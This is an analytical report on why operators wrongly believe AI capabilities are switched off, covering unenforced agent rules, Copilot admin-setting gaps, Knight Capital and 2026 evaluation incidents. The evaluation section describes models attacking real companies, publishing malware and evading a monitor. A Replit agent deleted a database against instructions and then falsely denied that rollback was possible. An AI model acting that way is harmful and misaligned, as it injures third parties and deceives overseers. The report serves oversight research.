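| Who judged, and how strictly | Rules with a matching control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, all 870 rules | 16.6% | 12.5–21.4% |
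| One practitioner, loose standard | 14.3% | 7.6–23.4% |
| Two practitioners, strict standard | 4.4% | 2.6–6.7% |

*Share of the retrieved security rules for which Yan found a matching built-in control.*

The range of roughly 4 to 16 per cent comes mainly from the choice of standard. For the rule "run npm publish only when cutting a release", a control can block the command or ask for approval every time, but it can't detect whether a release is under way. Such a control meets the loose standard because it can target the command, but fails the strict one because it can't express the condition. It could still protect a developer willing to approve every use of the command, so the strict figure of 4.4 per cent probably understates how many rules the built-in controls could help with. On either standard, most of the rules have no matching control.

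The wording of a rule is not a reliable clue either. By the model's labels, 23 per cent of rules beginning with "never" had a match, compared with 19 per cent for "do not" and 7 per cent for "must", but the uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap.

People can misunderstand what a setting does even after reading the manual. Before labelling began, Yan drew up a reference table of Claude Code's controls. A later check found that it wrongly listed additionalDirectories as a setting that limits which folders the agent can use, when it actually gives the agent access to more folders. The table was also imprecise about network access. A list of allowed internet domains restricts the agent only if the developer also turns on a strict mode or the organisation imposes a lockdown. Neither mistake changed a label in the study, but a developer who only filled in the list could easily believe that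 the agent was cut off from every other site.

The sample isn't random, because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance. Of the projects sampled, 58 per cent had no stars, which users give to projects that interest them. The extraction program also missed rules phrased as flat statements. When a practitioner read 50 files in full and found 95 security rules, the program had caught 63 of them, or 66.3 per cent (interval 48.8 to 82.0). Nobody knows whether the rules it missed have matching controls as often as the ones it caught. In a separate published collection of CLAUDE.md files, the model found matches for 25.1 per cent of the rules, but no person checked them.

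A rule without a matching control may still be effective. A team may have its own scripts that scan for secrets, which Yan didn't look for. The model may also simply follow the rule. Yan cites earlier work in which removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1 per cent, so the sentence had evidently been suppressing the behaviour, in the sense used earlier.

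Yan didn't ask the developers what they believed, so the study can't show how many of them thought their rules were binding. Yan's argument that developers mistakenly believe this rests on the lack of feedback. Faulty code fails to compile or fails a test, but a developer who writes a security rule in CLAUDE.md gets no warning if nothing enforces it. Yan therefore proposes that the agent's software mark each rule that no control enforces.

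### A setting that covers only some routes

In Copilot, an agent is a customised version of the assistant with its own instructions, data sources and skills. A company might have one for expense claims and another for questions about leave. Administrators can set who may use agents, and one of the options is "No users". In its July 2025 documentation, Microsoft defined this to mean that no users in the organisation can access agents.

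The following month, reports appeared that a policy against all user access did not block every agent. According to Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents*, administrators found that employees could still install some agents, including ExpenseTrackerBot and HRQueryAgent. The administrators had to block each agent separately with typed commands. Nigeria's NCC-CSIRT, a government team that responds to computer security incidents, passed on a similar warning in *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Let Any Users Access AI Agents* and linked the problem to 107 agents added to Microsoft 365 that May.

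Both sources are only short summaries of other people's findings, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have published an account of the flaw. Joshua Berkowitz's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Flaw*, a September 2025 blog post based on a security news site, says instead that the administrators' restrictions applied only to the interface for managing agents, and that a second interface, open to every signed-in employee, did not enforce them. The post also says that Microsoft fixed this in August and told its customers, but no such message from Microsoft has come to light, so the fix is also unconfirmed.

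The two versions may describe different flaws, or one of them may be wrong. The 24-hour delay could explain a few of the complaints, but not why administrators needed to block agents one at a time. The reports support only the claim that some administrators chose "No users" and found agents that users could still reach. It is not known how many customers this affected or for how long.

If Berkowitz's version is right, the administrators closed one route and left another open, as at the law firm. The "No users" setting would also have made the mistake harder to notice. According to Microsoft's documentation, it would hide agents from the lists of available and deployed apps on one of the administrator's own pages, so an administrator who checked that page afterwards would have seen no agents there, whether or not employees could still reach them.

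Microsoft openly describes the limits of a neighbouring setting, so the evidence for it is better. Microsoft's agent settings page, as published in June 2026, has separate controls for using agents and for sharing them, and both offer the option "No users". For use, the option still means that nobody in the organisation can access agents. For sharing, it stops people from sharing an agent with the whole organisation, but they can still share it directly with specific colleagues. The sharing control also covers only agents made with Agent Builder, and Microsoft notes elsewhere that people can create and share agents through other tools, such as Copilot Studio. An administrator who knows what "No users" means for use could therefore wrongly assume that it blocks all sharing.

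In this second case, the sharing control works as Microsoft designed it. Its description explains its limits, but an administrator who reads only the label may tell colleagues that sharing is off.

### A fault that skips the rule

On 21 January 2026, customers first reported that Copilot was revealing the contents of emails it should have ignored. Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" in service advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Copilot Chat was picking up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even though they had confidential labels and a DLP policy excluded them. Other folders didn't appear to be affected.

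The organisations had correctly labelled the emails, written the policy and switched it on. The fault was in code that only Microsoft could change. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. According to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, the company hadn't disclosed how many customers the error affected and warned that its view of the scope might change as the investigation continued.

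Because the problem was limited to two folders, an administrator could have tested the policy and wrongly concluded that Copilot couldn't use confidential email. If the administrator had sent a labelled email to a colleague and asked Copilot to summarise it from the colleague's inbox, Copilot would have correctly left it out. That result would have been accurate for the inbox, but Copilot would have summarised the same message from the sender's Sent Items folder.

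Microsoft replied that the error hadn't given anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Copilot works with the user's permissions, so it summarised emails the user could already open. This narrows the harm considerably, and nothing in the reports suggests that the fault let one employee read another's confidential drafts.

But the reply concerns who may read the emails, while the DLP policy was meant to control what Copilot could process. An organisation might want to keep a document out of Copilot even for people who are allowed to read it because, for example, an employee might paste Copilot's summary into an email to a client, where the original's label no longer protects it. For an administrator worried about this, the control had failed for at least two weeks.

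Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* reproduces a longer statement in which Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot hadn't behaved as intended, since it should exclude protected content. Microsoft also wrote that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". This is true in the sense that the policies were still saved and active. The commanded state was correct throughout, and only the measured state, the summaries that customers saw on their screens, showed that anything was wrong.

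Customers could notice this fault because Copilot showed them the summaries. It might have been harder to find in records, since OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists a separate flaw that let Copilot reach files without leaving an audit trail.

### A scope that changes later

A setting can cover less a few months after an administrator chooses it. Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), a notice to administrators published on 12 November and numbered MC1185442, announced such a change for two of the company's own agents. The controls for other agents had previously applied to Researcher and Analyst too. From 15 December, the two would stay available to everyone with a Copilot licence, even in organisations that had disabled agents for some or all users. Microsoft described them as part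 of Copilot's core experience and gave customer feedback as the reason for the change.

By January, employees could open Researcher and Analyst from Copilot's Tools menu even if their administrator had chosen "No users" in October and changed nothing since. The setting still read "No users", and it kept the two agents out of the left-hand navigation and stopped users from calling them up by typing their names after an @ sign. Someone who looked for them in the usual place would have concluded that they were off.

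A separate control for blocking individual agents still worked. To remove Researcher and Analyst, an administrator had to know that the general setting no longer applied to them and then block both by name.

Microsoft announced this change a month in advance and told administrators to review their access controls, so anyone who read the notice and acted on it had no reason to be mistaken. But the notice expired on 14 February 2026, and an administrator who took over the job in March would have had to learn about the exception from the documentation. In May 2026, Microsoft noted in its guide to managing agents that Researcher and Analyst "will not fall under any agent-related settings". But the June 2026 version of the page for the setting itself still defined "No users" as meaning that nobody in the organisation can access agents, and did not mention the exception.

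Both statements can be true if Researcher and Analyst no longer count as agents. But the administrator presumably disabled agents to keep certain abilities away from employees, and the abilities of these two didn't change when Microsoft reclassified them. A restriction on a category of products covers only what the vendor decides belongs in that category.

The name of a control can promise more than its conditions allow, too. In April 2026 Microsoft released a policy for Windows called RemoveMicrosoftCopilotApp. Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026) lists three conditions for it to apply to a device and user:

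- The device also has Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations.
- The user didn't install the Copilot app.
- Nobody has launched the Copilot app in the last 28 days.

An answer on Microsoft's support site confirms that all three conditions must hold. An employee who opened the app last week therefore keeps it, and so does one who installed it personally. These are the employees who matter most if an administrator is worried about what people do with the app.

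Because the policy removes the Copilot app only where Microsoft 365 Copilot is also installed, another Copilot remains on the device. That condition makes sense for Microsoft's stated purpose, which was to leave people with a single Copilot app, but it means the policy can't leave any of an organisation's computers without an AI assistant. Users can also reinstall the app afterwards. Velasco, in *Microsoft Throws IT Admins a Bone With Ability to Remove Copilot*, mentions all of these conditions, yet describes the policy as letting administrators "completely remove Copilot". An administrator could easily use the same words in a report to management.

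### A retired function at Knight Capital

The most expensive documented case involves an ordinary trading program from before the current generation of AI. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than 460 million dollars because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

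Knight used a program called SMARS to divide each customer's order, known as the parent, into smaller child orders and send them to stock exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where a flag in an incoming order could still start it. In 2005 the firm moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg could no longer detect when a parent order was complete, so it would keep sending child orders if it was started.

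This did no harm for seven more years because nobody sent an order with the flag. People at Knight could reasonably have described Power Peg as switched off, but an order with the flag would still have activated it.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing a new scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part in it. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and Knight reused Power Peg's old flag to turn it on. The flag would start the new function on servers that had the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that didn't.

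Knight began to install the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody else reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. The firm therefore began the first day of the scheme believing that Power Peg was gone from all eight servers, but it was still on the eighth and was more dangerous than when Knight had retired it.

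From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Anyone who did glance at one might well have found the wording reassuring. No one had acted on the emails by the time the market opened at 9:30.

The seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders with the flag, started Power Peg, and sent child orders for each one without stopping. This led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion worth of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion worth of others it hadn't meant to sell.

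Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to stop it. While the orders were still going out, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. They apparently blamed the new code, a natural guess on its first morning. But those servers still had the old code, and with the new code gone, the flag started Power Peg there too. If the staff had known that Power Peg could still run, they might have looked for the server that had missed the update.

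Knight had also set a limit of $2 million for the account in which the unwanted shares collected. Like the rules in the CLAUDE.md files, this limit was not automatically enforced, so SMARS kept sending orders long after the account had passed it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits and couldn't stop an order.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before to comply with a new SEC rule on market access. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider what might happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, and later reviews didn't cover unused code on the servers. Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the charges, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under that rule. In the SEC's view, a simple double-check of the installation could have found the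 missed server and prevented the losses. A retest in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg could no longer stop.

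## Test environments wrongly believed to be cut off from the internet

AI companies test new models for hacking skills before releasing them, usually in environments meant to have no internet connection. In 2026 several companies discovered that some of these environments could reach the internet. The fullest account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during exercises that Anthropic had thought had no internet access.

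### A false sentence in the prompt

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests, in which the model has to break into another machine on a simulated network and find a piece of secret information (the flag) hidden there. Irregular, a security-testing company, built the environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that the environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access. The prompts did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

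In fact, the internet connection was live. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the faulty configuration until July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a blog post from August, also says the access was unintended. It adds that a tester might want a connection because real attackers use the internet and some tests are less realistic without it. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the two companies understood these tests differently. Neither account explains who had assumed what.

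The sentence in the prompt did not enforce any restriction. Anthropic says checking every path to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### Three months without detection

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents takes place. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. |
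| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests and stops all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three incidents. |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations, but can't reach one of them. |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account. |

*Timeline according to Anthropic.*

The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six runs, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins, and four of the six involved the same organisation. The true number is higher, because the review missed a fourth incident, from January. The rate is also a poor measure of how dangerous a connected test environment is, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had a live connection.

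The break-ins tended to come late in a run. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely at the first organisation, the model directed about 1,800 actions at its intended target before it found the real company. Irregular also says that the trouble usually began after hundreds of turns. A tester who watched only the first hour would probably have seen the model working as intended.

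### Harm to the three organisations

Claude Opus 4.7 caused what Anthropic considers the most serious harm. Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic reported that in the most aggressive of these runs the model also downloaded users' email addresses, collected their chat histories and deleted an account.

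Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One of them exposed a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them, so the damage was probably less than one would expect from the number of systems. According to *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), an outsider correctly identified the package, so Anthropic isn't the only source for this part of the account.

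An unreleased research model tried to enter several outside systems and got into one company's system. It downloaded files there and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything.

### How the models took over the mistake

The models adopted Anthropic's mistaken belief that the test machines had no internet access, and reasonably inferred from it that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Realistic details were little warning of the mistake, because testers deliberately put such details into these environments.

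Each model eventually came across signs that its target was real, but they responded differently. Mythos 5 wrote early on that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be a real and unacceptable attack. It then convinced itself again that everything was simulated, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026. When security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

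The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was connected to a complete replica. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but carried on. It generally assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the test network could reach it and the name matched. Its mistake was about what it was permitted to target, so a sentence naming the permitted targets might have stopped it even if correcting the sentence about internet access had not.

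The research model was the newest and the only one to stop after recognising a real target, but this is weak evidence that newer models behave better. Anthropic warned in July that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, and its later work supports the warning. It restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. The model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of these replays, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

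Anthropic also replayed moments from the other two incidents after editing what the model had just seen.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Replays in which the model still acted against the outside target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
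| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% |

*Replays by Anthropic. The last figure covers only the original way of publishing the package; in 22 per cent of those replays the model looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.*

Hints that the target was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that the target might be real, but no less likely to act, whereas a plain statement stopped it. This is consistent with the idea that the false sentence in the prompt caused much of the problem, although none of these replays corrected that sentence alone. Plain statements can also quickly become less effective. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the permitted targets immediately before its next action, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time, compared with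 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The mistake could also have spread to a monitor. Anthropic has a monitoring system, built on a language model, that reads records of a model's work afterwards and flags dangerous conduct. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the events as not real. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A developer who relied on the monitor as an independent check would have taken its result as confirmation of the original false belief.

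### The five failures in this case

All five failures that can follow from wrongly believing that a capability has been removed occurred here, though in one case the models made the error.

Anthropic ran the models with their safety training but without the classifiers that accompany released models, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and actions. It leaves classifiers off to measure a model's full capabilities, and acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is contained. It later found that the classifiers for its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents, but within the first few thousand words, because the instructions openly describe an attack exercise. Leaving them on would have prevented the test, so Anthropic could realistically have added only a network block or a monitor designed for such tests.

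Nobody monitored the tests closely enough. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Irregular has replied that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test, so a rare real attack is hard to pick out. That is a fair point about judging attacks, but it applies less to detecting the connection, because any internet traffic is a warning in an environment that is supposed to have no internet access.

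The models saw signs of the internet connection for hours but misread them, and nobody had asked them to report such signs. Neither company's account indicates that a person saw signs of the connection before July and explained them away.

Anthropic mistakenly believed that the test environments were cut off from the internet, and told the models so in the prompt. It discovered the mistake about three months after the first of these incidents, and only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

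### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The incident OpenAI describes in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) closely resembles the one involving Opus 4.7. The test was meant to be isolated, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model mistook the real website for part of the simulation. CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved in Irregular's tests.

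Meta said that its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Even if both statements are true, they don't address the main problem, because a model can reach the internet without escaping if its test environment is already connected.

Google's case became public in September. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed this only after the Wall Street Journal reported it (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real, that the companies suffered no harm, and that this was not a case of misalignment (Eastern Eye, *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*).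 The model reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

ETV Bharat reports that Google saw no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. If Google's description is accurate, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7. But it stopped only after entering the systems, and the isolation had failed completely. Irregular says it told all the affected AI companies about the fault in late July, which would be about seven weeks before the public learned of Google's case from a newspaper.

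Irregular says all the disclosures stem from one underlying issue in a single test scenario. But Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents, and SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* names Irregular as the builder of the fourth test as well. Irregular's post deals mainly with the company name that matched a real domain, which may explain the difference. Still, a customer who read only Irregular's summary might check one scenario and miss the others.

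According to Semafor's unnamed source, Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Irregular also promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, but none appears to have come out by early November 2026.

Anthropic has also engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to conduct an independent investigation of all four of its incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the investigation will initially run for eight weeks and that METR will have access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR has argued that such investigations should establish which safeguards were active and whether the model would have gone further under other conditions, according to The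 Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on these incidents yet, but it has published other work on Anthropic that is easy to confuse with those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November study of how Anthropic uses AI in its research is separate from the investigation. METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

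Two other incidents from July 2026 involved different errors. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the test environment was isolated, but the models broke out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, as its *Incident Report* explains. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) likewise warns against treating conduct outside a task's scope as an escape.

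### Faulty setup or bad conduct

In July Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training that should make a model act as its developers intend. Even then, it conceded that Mythos 5 had gone further to publish the package than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. In September Anthropic withdrew part of its earlier defence because it now thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It also faulted the models themselves for biased reasoning and recklessness.

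There is still a good case for the operational view. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they had done. The setup also pushed the research model to look beyond its assigned target, because that target shut down automatically after 24 hours and left the model with a task it couldn't complete. When Anthropic replayed that moment with new instructions that let the model abandon an impossible task without penalty, the model did so every time, within four turns.

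The operational view fits Mythos 5 less well. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1 per cent as real during the incident. The model could recognise the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task kept it from doing so. The gap was narrower for the research model, at 66 per cent against 31 per cent, over the stretch in which it was actively considering whether the systems were real.

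Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The setup alone can't explain these differences. The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Also, when the models concluded that their surroundings were simulated, this time they were right.

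Anthropic has a partial explanation for Mythos 5's results. During development, it trained one version of the model with exercises that reward accepting failure when a task is legitimately blocked, and another without them. It released the version trained without the exercises, which employees found more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's conduct, but it hasn't found a single root cause.

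Nobody at AISI was mistaken about the internet connection in its tests, but Mythos 5 still accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded. The model was used in 43 of the 122 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic itself called the behaviour severe. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, the model often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, so it could evidently form this false belief even when no operator was mistaken about the connection. The same article reports that its attacks became no less frequent when AISI's researchers specified that there was a real person on the other side. This conflicts with Anthropic's replays, in which a plain statement did stop the model, so an accurate prompt can't be relied on to contain it.

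Almost all the evidence about the models' conduct in Irregular's environments comes from Anthropic. The company's revision of its July interpretation is easier to believe because it made its models look worse, which was against its own interest. Anthropic's original label still seems roughly right for the research model. It seems half right for Opus 4.7, which had no list of permitted targets but almost never raised the question of whether it was allowed to attack a company it had identified as real. The label understates the problem for Mythos 5. Operators should still fix the internet connection first, because a closed network would have kept all of these models away from the three organisations, however bad their reasoning was.

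Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on an Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that their surroundings weren't real, so a model that suspects a test more often may also mistake a live network for a simulation more often.

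## How people conclude that a capability is gone

Operators see a chat window and a settings page, but rarely the enforcement point. They usually conclude that a capability is gone because the model refuses a request, its output includes a statement that it can't do the task, the button has disappeared, or the toggle reads "off". Each of these signs is evidence, but often for a narrower conclusion than the operator draws.

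### The model refuses

Suppose the law firm's administrator asks the assistant to open a web page, and it answers that it isn't allowed to. The model has declined one request, in one wording, on one day, and it may still be able to open the page. A refusal on policy grounds even suggests that it can, since there is little reason to forbid something impossible. Ronchetti found that models that have undergone unlearning can also refuse questions while keeping most of the knowledge.

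A model's refusal in a plain chat is weak evidence that it will refuse once it has tools. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites research in which adding tools made models violate policies more often under identical prompts. It also cites evidence that a model's text can differ from the tool calls it executes. An administrator who reads "I won't open that page" would therefore need to check the record of tool calls to know whether the assistant opened it.

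Some refusals sound like technical facts. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) analyses one model's replies, including "this functionality is not available", and argues that the model was following a policy, partly because it gave such reasons selectively, for instance when the user asked it to judge its provider. A close reading of one model's replies can't establish the cause. An operator has less time to study the replies, and can't tell a policy from a real limit by the wording alone.

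### The model says it cannot

A language model can't directly inspect the software around it. It produces a sentence such as "I can't browse the web" from its training and its context, which may include a list of tools. If that list is complete and current, the sentence is fair evidence of which tools the vendor has offered the model. But the model may also have learned the sentence from older assistants' conversations, or be repeating what the operator wrote. If an administrator writes "You have no internet access" in the system prompt and then asks the assistant whether it has access, the answer will probably repeat the administrator's own belief. Claude models adopted Anthropic's belief in much the same way during the hacking tests.

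In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. According to his public posts, the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to change nothing. No control enforced that instruction. The agent then falsely told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all earlier versions. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the platform had backups from which users could restore a project.

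Lemkin discovered the mistake because he wanted his data back, so he tested the denial. An operator who asks an agent whether it can delete the live database, and is relieved to hear that it can't, has no similar reason to check. This is a single incident, known mainly from one user's account, so we can't infer from it how often agents make false denials.

Researchers have measured a related ability, how well models predict their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them try the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

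In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline paid tasks, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model would succeed at about half. After eight tasks, all the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time, even though they could see their results on the tasks they had accepted. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to accept fewer tasks and earned more as a result. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

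Newer models also overestimate their abilities. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their success at command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. On one benchmark, the average prediction exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) let each model answer a question itself or delegate it. Every model kept more questions than it answered correctly.

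Models usually claim too much, but that doesn't make their denials trustworthy. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks and claims it can solve 80. If 30 of those claims are wrong, the other 50 are right, so the remaining 10 tasks it can solve are among the 20 it said it couldn't. Half of its denials are then false, although it is overconfident overall. The self-assessment paper similarly warns that a model could keep the right number of questions but choose the wrong ones.

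These experiments also concern skill at tasks, whereas an operator usually wants to know about tools and permissions. None of them measures how often a model falsely denies having a tool or permission. *When Tools Get in the Way* comes closer, because it examines demonstrably false claims of inability that are triggered by the mere presence of a tool in the model's context. Showing that the model could have answered the question requires a matched test without the tool, which the paper notes is missing from existing benchmarks.

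False denials can go uncorrected because people tend to accept them. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) looked at messages in which ChatGPT said it couldn't do something, such as browse the web. These messages stopped the students' tasks, and students who received them were less likely to return. The association doesn't prove that the messages drove students away, but someone who leaves won't find out that the message was wrong.

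A model can also claim to have done something that it hasn't. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations in which people asked for things the model couldn't do, and found five kinds of response: refusing, answering with qualifications, steering the user towards a different task, attempting the task without mentioning any limit, and fabricating compliance. Fabricated compliance is a particular risk for an operator who types "stop using the web from now on" into the chat, because the model may agree even though no setting has changed.

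### The button has disappeared

When a button disappears, the user can no longer start the function from that place in that app. They may still be able to start it another way, as they could with Microsoft's Researcher and Analyst agents after these disappeared from the usual menu. In an AI agent, the model also chooses and calls tools itself, without needing a button, so hiding the button restricts only the user.

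Chatbot memory can work without the user pressing anything. In a common design, the software stores facts from earlier conversations, retrieves the ones that seem relevant and adds them to the model's context. A person who never sees this happen may reasonably assume that the chatbot can't remember earlier conversations.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues interviewed 40 young people in China for *Ghost of the past* (2023), though the interviews apparently took place in 2024. Nearly all of the participants had used ChatGPT. The paper describes 28 of the 40 as totally unaware that chatbots used memory, but its next sentence describes the same 28 as aware of it, so the figure is unreliable. The paper is clearer that only 5 of the 40 showed an understanding of long-term memory and that 35 had never opened the panel for managing it. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything.

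Most of these participants didn't know about memory, and none had switched it off. Someone who doesn't know about memory, like someone who mistakenly believes it has been removed, sees no reason to watch what the chatbot stores.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 18 Chinese users described how they thought memory worked. A common belief was that it lasted for only one conversation, so some participants opened a new chat to make the model forget. Opening a new chat does clear the old conversation from the model's context, but it doesn't necessarily delete facts that the software has saved elsewhere. Other participants made the opposite mistake and thought that memory fed their conversations into the model's training.

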